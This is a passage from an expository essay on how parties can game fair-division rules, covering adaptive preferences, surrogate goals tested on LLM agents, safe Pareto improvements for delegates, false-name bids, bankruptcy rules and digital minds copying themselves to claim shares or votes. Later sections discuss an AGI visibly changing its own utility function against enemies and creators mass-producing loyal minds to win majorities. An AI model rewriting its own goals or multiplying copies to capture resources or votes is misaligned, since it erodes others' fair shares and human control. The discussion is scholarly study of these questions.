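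He also observed that adaptation usually lowers the value people place on what is out of reach, often further than necessary, while planning raises the value they place on what is available. A division rule that normalizes everyone's values treats the two changes alike. Suppose Ann originally gets 80 units of satisfaction from the lake and 20 from the forest. She could talk herself out of wanting the lake until it was worth only 5, or learn to love the forest until it was worth 320. Rescaled to 100 points, both come to 20 for the lake and 80 for the forest, so she gets the forest either way. But if she talked herself out of the lake, she gets 20 units of satisfaction from the forest, less than the 50 she would originally have had from half of everything, while if she learned to love the forest, she gets 320.

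Colburn objects to adaptation because it involves covert influence, meaning that a person's wants have an explanation the person can't be aware of. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. Colburn argues that adaptation can't be bad just because it is unconscious, since people don't consciously form their wish for food or sleep either.

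On this view, it matters how Ann came to love the forest, because Ben gains 30 points from the change and so has a reason to bring it about. Her approval of her new wants doesn't settle the question. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was brought up to want to be obedient and therefore suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. But Bruckner argues, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, that many wants other philosophers dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing.

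### Liking what one already has

Ann lost points because she came to love the forest before the division. If she had already owned it, the same love could have made her better off. In *Learning to Like What You Have*, Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2003) study barter between people who each own one of two goods and need both.

Suppose Ann owns a forest, Ben owns a lake, and a fraction *q* of either is worth 100√*q* points to each of them. Without a deal, each has 100 points. Under Nash's bargaining rule, they trade half the forest for half the lake, and each has 141.4. Now Ann becomes attached to her forest, so that keeping all of it is worth an extra 20 points to her and keeping part of it proportionally less. Having no deal is now less bad for her, so Ben has to offer more. She keeps 60% of the forest and gets 47% of the lake, which together are worth 146.1 points by her original values,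 and Ben's total falls to 135.9.

If Ben becomes equally attached to his lake, each keeps 63% of what they own, and both end up with 140.1. They trade too little, but neither would gain by being the only one to give up the attachment. The paper proves that in its model a little attachment always benefits whoever has it, however attached the other side is, and that evolution never eliminates it. As with other inherited biases, the attachment works only if others can see it.

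The paper offers this as an explanation for why owners often value things more than buyers do. When experimenters gave coffee mugs to every other student in a class, the owners valued them at about twice what the other students would pay. Similar gaps appear in markets where people gain nothing by exaggerating, which suggests that the attachment is real rather than a bargaining tactic.

People don't foresee it, however. Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, found that people without an object underestimated how much they would value it once they had it. If this holds for forests, Ann would overestimate how much she would mind losing the lake.

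### Something harmless to threaten

Ann can also come to care about something unimportant so that her enemies will attack it instead of what she really values. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and so comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere, and nobody dies if he carries out the threat.

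*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a more ordinary threat, to spend $100 on adverts attacking a business unless its owner leaves the local market. Suppose Ben makes this threat to Ann's AI agent, which gives in three times out of four. When it refuses, Ben runs the adverts, which cost Ann $1,000. Now suppose Ann makes the agent mind Ben burning $100 exactly as much as it minds the adverts. Ben can threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent still gives in three times out of four. When it refuses, Ben burns his $100 and Ann loses nothing. She saves $250 per threat on average, and Ben does as well as before.

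Baumann wants the substitute goal to leave the person making the threat no better or worse off. If the substitute is easier to threaten than the original goal, it invites more extortion. If it is harder to threaten, the threatener may punish the change by attacking the original goal. Ben might still choose the adverts because the agent minds both threats equally, so Ann could also make the agent slightly less willing to give in to that threat.

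Ben must also know about the substitute goal and believe it is real. If he doesn't, he threatens the original goal, and Ann is no worse off than if she hadn't changed. But an agent that already has the new goal would rather keep it secret, because people can only threaten what they know about. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal in from the start.

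Crowding is a problem here too. If many agents adopt substitutes, each may prefer a rare one that attracts few threats. If Ann's relatives all choose different ones, threatening to kill Ann may still work best, because it frightens the whole family at once.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* describes a bolder version. An AI that wants paperclips and expects to meet enemies visibly changes its goals so that it considers green paperclips terrible. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips. But the changed AI would spend resources preventing and perhaps destroying green paperclips, and enemies who understood the trick might not make any. Baumann considers a similar idea, in which carrying out a threat produces something the agent originally wanted, and calls it particularly brittle.

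Oesterheld and colleagues tested ordinary surrogate goals on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat and a substitute that would be just as burdensome for the threatener, and checked whether a model responded to both the same way. Training the model on examples worked much better than explaining the goal in a prompt.

A three-step program did about as well as training and had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The model checks whether a message contains the substitute threat, rewrites it as the normal threat it stands for, and then answers the rewritten threat in a fresh conversation, because it might give in less often if it knew that the threat could hurt nobody. The model that answers has no new goal, so Ben has to check the whole program; he couldn't find the substitute by inspecting the model's values. The training used GPT-3.5, an old model, so a simple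 prompt might work better today.

### New aims for both delegates

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a term from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). In the paper's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, ignore a desert until geologists find oil there. Each parliament lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country arms, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both arm.

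Instead, the parliaments can jointly tell their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war.

| | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions count it | Without armies, as the countries count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
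| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so each should demand the desert exactly when it would have done so with an army. The result is either the same for both countries or better for both. For instance, if each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know how often the commissions will demand it.

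An improvement is "safe" in this sense if every principal is certain to do at least as well, by their original values, as they would with delegates who kept those values. The principals don't have to agree on a fair share, because their delegates still contest the desert as delegates with the original values would. The condition depends on delegates treating games with the same structure in the same way and ignoring options that are always worse.

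Each country must see the other's instructions and make its own depend on them. If only Aliceland gave up its army, Bobbesia would do better to arm. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that verifying that a delegate really has the altered aims may take deep insight into its reasoning. That seems out of reach when the people with something at stake make the decision themselves.

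They offer a substitute that requires no change of aims. Melting ice opens a mostly unclaimed seaway between two countries. If one country sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, they get 5 and 0. If both send navies, each gets −10, and if both make announcements, each gets 2. Instead of acting, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have agreed beforehand what to do in each case, which sometimes means drawing lots. If both write "navy", each gets −4 on average. If one writes "navy" and the other "announcement", they get 5 and 2, and if both write "announcement", each gets 3.2. Every value is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so each country should write what it would otherwise have done. Observers only have to check afterwards that the countries kept to the agreement.

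### Why a party might refuse

Making conflict less harmful can encourage people to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, expects parties to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if it doesn't make the other side bargain harder. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands still has something to lose from conflict under its new values. If its maker sets the demands afterwards, knowing that conflict is now harmless, the maker may demand more.

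*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that bargain as they otherwise would, but switch to a better outcome if their demands clash. Under certain conditions, each side prefers to use such a program, and neither ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. Two AIs that each insist on $80 of $100 would then get at least $20 each instead of nothing. But each must be able to check how the other's program would have responded to different opponents, and must expect the other not to punish it for offering the switch.

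In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured how often such improvements exist in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made improvements on paper, like the one for the seaway, much more common and more valuable. It also made agreeing on one harder, because the players could use the payments to shift the gains from one to the other.

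## A value system that multiplies its representatives

So far, Ann has changed her values or sent a delegate in her place. She could also send a delegate and turn up herself.

Suppose Ann, Ben and their sister Mia share $1,200 equally, so each gets $400. If Ann invents a cousin and collects the cousin's share, the money is split four ways and she gets $600. With nine invented cousins she gets $1,000, and Ben and Mia get $100 each.

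This rule is strategyproof only for a fixed list of parties, and Ann has changed the list. The 100-point budget doesn't stop her, because each cousin gets a budget too. Even a rule under which no group can gain by lying together may fail. Chen and colleagues' rule for the coast gives Ann and Ben 500 metres each if both want all of it. If Ann adds a cousin who also wants all of it, she and the cousin get 667 metres between them.

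### False names in auctions

In internet auctions, one person can pose as several bidders by using several e-mail addresses. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a rule false-name-proof if every bidder always does best by bidding honestly under a single name.

They show that a famous truthful auction, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, fails this test. It charges each winner the amount the other bidders lose because that winner takes part. Suppose two items are for sale. Ann values each at $7, while Ben values the pair at $12 and a single item at nothing. Ann wins both items and pays $12, the value Ben would have received if she hadn't bid.

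Now suppose Ann bids $7 for one item under her own name and $7 for the other under a false one. Without the bid under her own name, Ben would win, and the other bidders would have $12 of value. With it, they have $7, which belongs to Ann's false name. Ann therefore pays the difference, $5, for the first item. She also pays $5 for the second, so she saves $2 in total.

Yokoo and colleagues also prove that no auction for combinations of items can be false-name-proof and always give the items to those who value them most. Suppose such an auction existed, and Ben still wanted only the pair, at $12. If Ann wants only one item and Mia only the other, at $10 each, the sisters should win. The auction can't charge Ann much more than $2, because she could claim a value just above $2 and still win, and it couldn't charge her more than she claimed. The same is true of Mia.

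A single buyer who values both items at $10 each could pose as the two sisters and pay about $4. To be false-name-proof, the auction must charge her no more than that when she bids under one name. But then a buyer who values each item at only $5, and should lose to Ben, could claim to value each at $10 and get both for about $4.

### A cake that shrinks

Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting*, extended the problem to cake cutting. Like Chen and colleagues, they assume that each party wants certain parts and values those parts evenly. They prove that no rule, even a randomized one, can be both false-name-proof and proportional. When everyone wants the whole coast, a proportional rule has to give equal shares, so a party can again gain by inventing a cousin.

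Their own rule gives up proportionality. It cuts the coast wherever a part that someone wants begins or ends. If only one party wants a stretch, that party gets all of it. If two want it, each gets half, and each additional claimant halves everyone's piece again, with the rest left unallocated. The rule draws lots to decide who gets which piece. The table shows the result when everyone wants the whole coast.

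| Claimants | Each gets | Coast handed out | Coast wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 metres | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 250 metres | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 125 metres | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 62.5 metres | 31% | 69% |
| 10 | 2 metres | 2% | 98% |

If Ann adds one false name, each of her pieces is half as long as before, so her total stays the same. With two false names, she gets three quarters of what she had. The rule is also envy-free, and no envy-free, false-name-proof rule can guarantee less waste in the worst case. Two pieces must never be worth more than one piece was before the extra name was added, so each new claimant must at least halve the pieces.

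But Ann can still use a false name against Ben. When both want the whole coast, inventing a cousin leaves her share at 500 metres but cuts Ben's from 500 to 250. She could threaten to do this unless he hands over 100 metres, and he would be better off agreeing.

Tsuruta and colleagues mention two less wasteful options. The organizer can serve claimants in the order they logged in, so that later names add nothing, but then the first to arrive may take everything. Or the organizer can make everyone collect in person under one name, and then split each stretch equally among everyone who wants it, because extra names only shrink the piece that Ann can collect.

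Another approach is to charge for names. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which a $10 reward is split equally among all names, and each name costs 10 cents. If three other people have one name each, a person with one name makes $2.40 after paying for it, and a person with two makes $3.80. The most profitable number is 14, which makes $6.84. If all four people reason this way, they can end up with 19 names each, making 60 cents apiece.

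The price per name would have to be $1.50 to stop the first extra name in this example. Honest people would pay that too, so each would keep only $1 of their $2.50. With 100 people, the price would have to be about 98% of an honest person's share. The organizer could charge only for extra names, but would then need to know which names are extra.

### Shares in proportion to claims

When a firm goes bankrupt, the law divides what is left according to its creditors' claims, so they usually don't get equal shares. Suppose a firm has $120 left and owes Ann $100 and Ben $200. Ben could transfer half of his claim to an invented creditor.

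| Rule | Ben keeps one claim | Ben splits it into two claims of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payments, up to each claim | Ann $60, Ben $60 | Ann $40, Ben $80 |
| Equal losses | Ann $10, Ben $110 | Ann $40, Ben $80 |
| Payments in proportion to claims | Ann $40, Ben $80 | Ann $40, Ben $80 |

Claimants gain by splitting under equal payments and by merging under equal losses. Under equal losses, for example, two creditors with claims of $100 each would get $80 in total if they stayed separate and $110 if they merged. The proportional rule is the only one under which neither splitting nor merging changes the total.

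Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, credit O'Neill (1982) with the requirement that splitting or merging claims should never change the total paid on them. This requirement leads to proportional shares. Ann and Ben can split their claims into 300 claims of $1 without changing what either receives. Equal claims should get equal shares, so each gets 40 cents. Merging the claims again doesn't change the totals, so Ann gets $40 for her 100 claims and Ben gets $80 for his 200. Ju and colleagues show that the result holds without assuming equal treatment, as long as the rule pays out everything, never takes money from a claimant, and allows for at least three possible claimants.

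They also find that under equal division creditors cannot gain by shifting claims among themselves, but only while the list of creditors is fixed, because even a creditor with a claim of zero would get a full share.

Someone has to establish the claims first, though. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) point out in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* that under the usual rules a larger claim never gets less, so creditors have a reason to exaggerate. They cite a 2012 result by Ashlagi and others that when creditors can claim any amount up to a common limit, a wide class of rules, including all those in the table, leads to equal shares. Ann and Ben would each claim the full $120 and get $60. Ben could then invent a creditor who also claims $120, and collect $80 between the two names. So if no one checks the claims, the proportional rule is as open to false names as equal division is.

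Checking claims also makes honest creditors pay to prove what they are owed. Zumer and colleagues find that the proportional rule keeps everyone honest only if proving a true claim costs nothing and each falsely claimed dollar costs at least a dollar. When total claims are many times larger than the estate, each extra dollar claimed brings in almost nothing, so even a small fee makes it not worth proving.

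For two creditors, they prove that a rule from the Talmud keeps claims honest over the widest range of such costs. Each creditor gets whatever the other doesn't claim, and they split the rest evenly. Ann claims only $100 of the $120, so Ben gets $20 plus half of the remaining $100, for a total of $70. Claims stay honest under this rule as long as proof costs at most 50 cents per dollar and a false claim costs at least 50 cents per dollar. But if Ben splits his claim into two of $100, any rule that treats equal claims equally gives him $80. So the rule that best protects honesty rewards splitting, while the rule that removes any gain from splitting or merging claims can't guarantee honesty if proof costs anything.

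A debt can usually be checked against a contract, but no contract states how much of an orchard, or of outer space, should go to a set of values. Dworkin's islanders avoid this problem by starting with equal numbers of clamshells. If two delegates have to share Ann's clamshells, they can't buy more than she could. But somebody has to count the islanders before handing out the clamshells, and Ann's values could still gain a larger share if each delegate were counted as an islander.

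### When the extra claimants are real

An in-person check, or a fee for extra names, works against Ann's cousins because they don't exist. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also consider a player who creates extra participants and binds each to its own aims. One of their examples is competition between firms that, like Ann's and Ben's, choose quantities.

If Ann registers a second company and runs both herself, nothing changes, because only her total output matters. Suppose instead she makes the two companies permanently independent, so each pursues only its own profit. The three firms then make 7.5 units each. Ann's two earn $112.50 together and Ben's earns $56.25, the same as when she paid her manager the best sales bonus. Ben's best reply is to split his firm into three, Ann's best reply to that is to have four, and their combined profit shrinks at every step.

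Someone who can create minds could do the same with values. Suppose Ann cares most about preserving forests, and she creates a mind that cares about forests and also about music. That mind is a separate individual with sincere wishes, so it would pass tests for false values or a fake identity.

The new mind doesn't have to agree with Ann very much. Suppose *n* parties share equally, and the new mind will spend a fraction *s* of its share on forests. The part of the whole that goes to forests rises from 1/*n* to

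(1 + *s*)/(*n* + 1),

which is an increase whenever *s* is more than 1/*n*. If there were three parties to begin with, the mind must spend more than a third of its share on forests, and if there were a hundred, more than 1% is enough. The condition is the same however many such minds she creates. If Ann starts with a third and adds 97 minds that each spend half of their share on forests, forests get 49.5% of everything, and Ben and Mia are left with 1% each.

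*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes a possible society where software minds with moral status can copy themselves quickly. Their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in centuries. If these minds had the same right to a basic income as humans, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live on, though a digital mind might still manage on it.

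Voting is even more exposed, because a majority can take everything. Among three voters, Ann needs only two loyal copies to have three votes out of five and decide how to divide the whole. This can happen without anyone planning it. Companies might make millions of minds because their work is profitable, and those minds would still have votes. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society has to change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of minds.

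### Counting by origin or by date

A society could fix the list of claimants on a certain date and let later minds draw on their creator's share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something like this for votes, where anyone who creates duplicates would divide their own voting power among them. Ann and her 97 new minds would share one third of the total, about 0.34% each, and she would gain nothing by making more. Shulman and Bostrom expect that we would change our constitutions in some such way if humans could duplicate themselves at will, so they think similar rules for digital minds might be acceptable.

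The new minds could object that they didn't choose how they came to exist. Each has a hundredth of Ben's share, although it may need and value resources as much as he does. Shulman and Bostrom themselves propose a principle that counts against this unequal division, which they call ontogeny non-discrimination. It holds that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they originated.

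In the later paper, they answer that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. For instance, a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive for making them. That may well work, but the copies would lose power for something their maker did.

The objection is weaker if a copy isn't a new person. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a nearly exact copy of a mind is a second person or the same person running twice. They also suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights jointly, much as we hold people responsible for what they did when they were younger. Joint rights fit exact copies best, because the more Ann's new minds differ from her, the less reason they have to accept a joint share.

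As with a date for fixing values, anyone who foresees this date can act before it arrives, in this case by creating more minds. If the rule also applied to humans, children born after the date would have to live on their parents' shares, and those with many siblings would get the least.

### One share for each set of values

Suppose each set of values gets one share, no matter how many minds hold it. Ann then gains nothing by making exact copies of herself. But someone has to decide how different two minds must be to count separately. If minds that agree 90% or more count as one, Ann can make minds that agree with her 89%. By the formula above, she would gain even if they agreed with her far less.

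The rule also penalizes people for agreeing. A million members of one faith would get the same share as one person with unusual opinions, so they could increase their share by splitting into two denominations over some minor point. If the rule instead weighted each set of values by its number of followers, a value system could again gain by copying its followers.

Minds also have interests apart from the values they share. Two minds that both want to save forests each need electricity to keep running, and a single share split between them might not be enough for either.

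*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, an online reply to Bostrom and Shulman, criticizes their list for adapting the spirit of human rights to new circumstances. It argues that the categories behind those rights won't survive an intelligence explosion and probably never described our own world well. If so, both people and sets of values may be too unstable to be counted.

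### Making new minds expensive

Shulman and Bostrom compare digital copying to a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They think a society with such machines would probably require parents to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits.

A bond of that size protects the welfare system but not the division. A digital mind may need very little, so its bond would be small, while its vote or equal share could be worth a great deal. To remove Ann's incentive, the bond would have to match what the new mind brings her. Only the rich could then afford to create minds, and everyone else would be shut out, even people who want a child and have no interest in its vote. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such limits would infringe reproductive liberty if we applied them to humans.

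Bonds and permits don't settle what to do about a mind that someone has created illegally, which may have as strong a claim to a share as anyone else. Granting the mind a full share rewards illegal copying, but if society refuses, it is again judging minds by their origin.

### Guaranteed minimums

Shares could also depend on bargaining power rather than numbers, so that a party would gain from appearing as several only if this made it stronger. Shulman and Bostrom think this comes too close to "might makes right", and it gives nothing to those too weak to bargain.

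They also propose a compromise in which existing people keep a fixed part of the resources, however many minds come later. In one of their examples, humans get 0.01% of all resources, and digital minds that benefit far more from resources get the rest. Because advanced AI could make the total so large, they think this might be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything. The later paper tentatively suggests a larger part, such as 10%, for the humans alive now. A fixed part protects Ben and Mia from Ann's new minds, but it doesn't settle how to divide the remainder, where each creator still gains by adding claimants.

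A floor also needs someone to uphold it once humans are a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. This would use Ann's method to support a compromise. They ask whether it is wrong to design minds to consent, and note that many people would object to engineering children's dispositions in this way.
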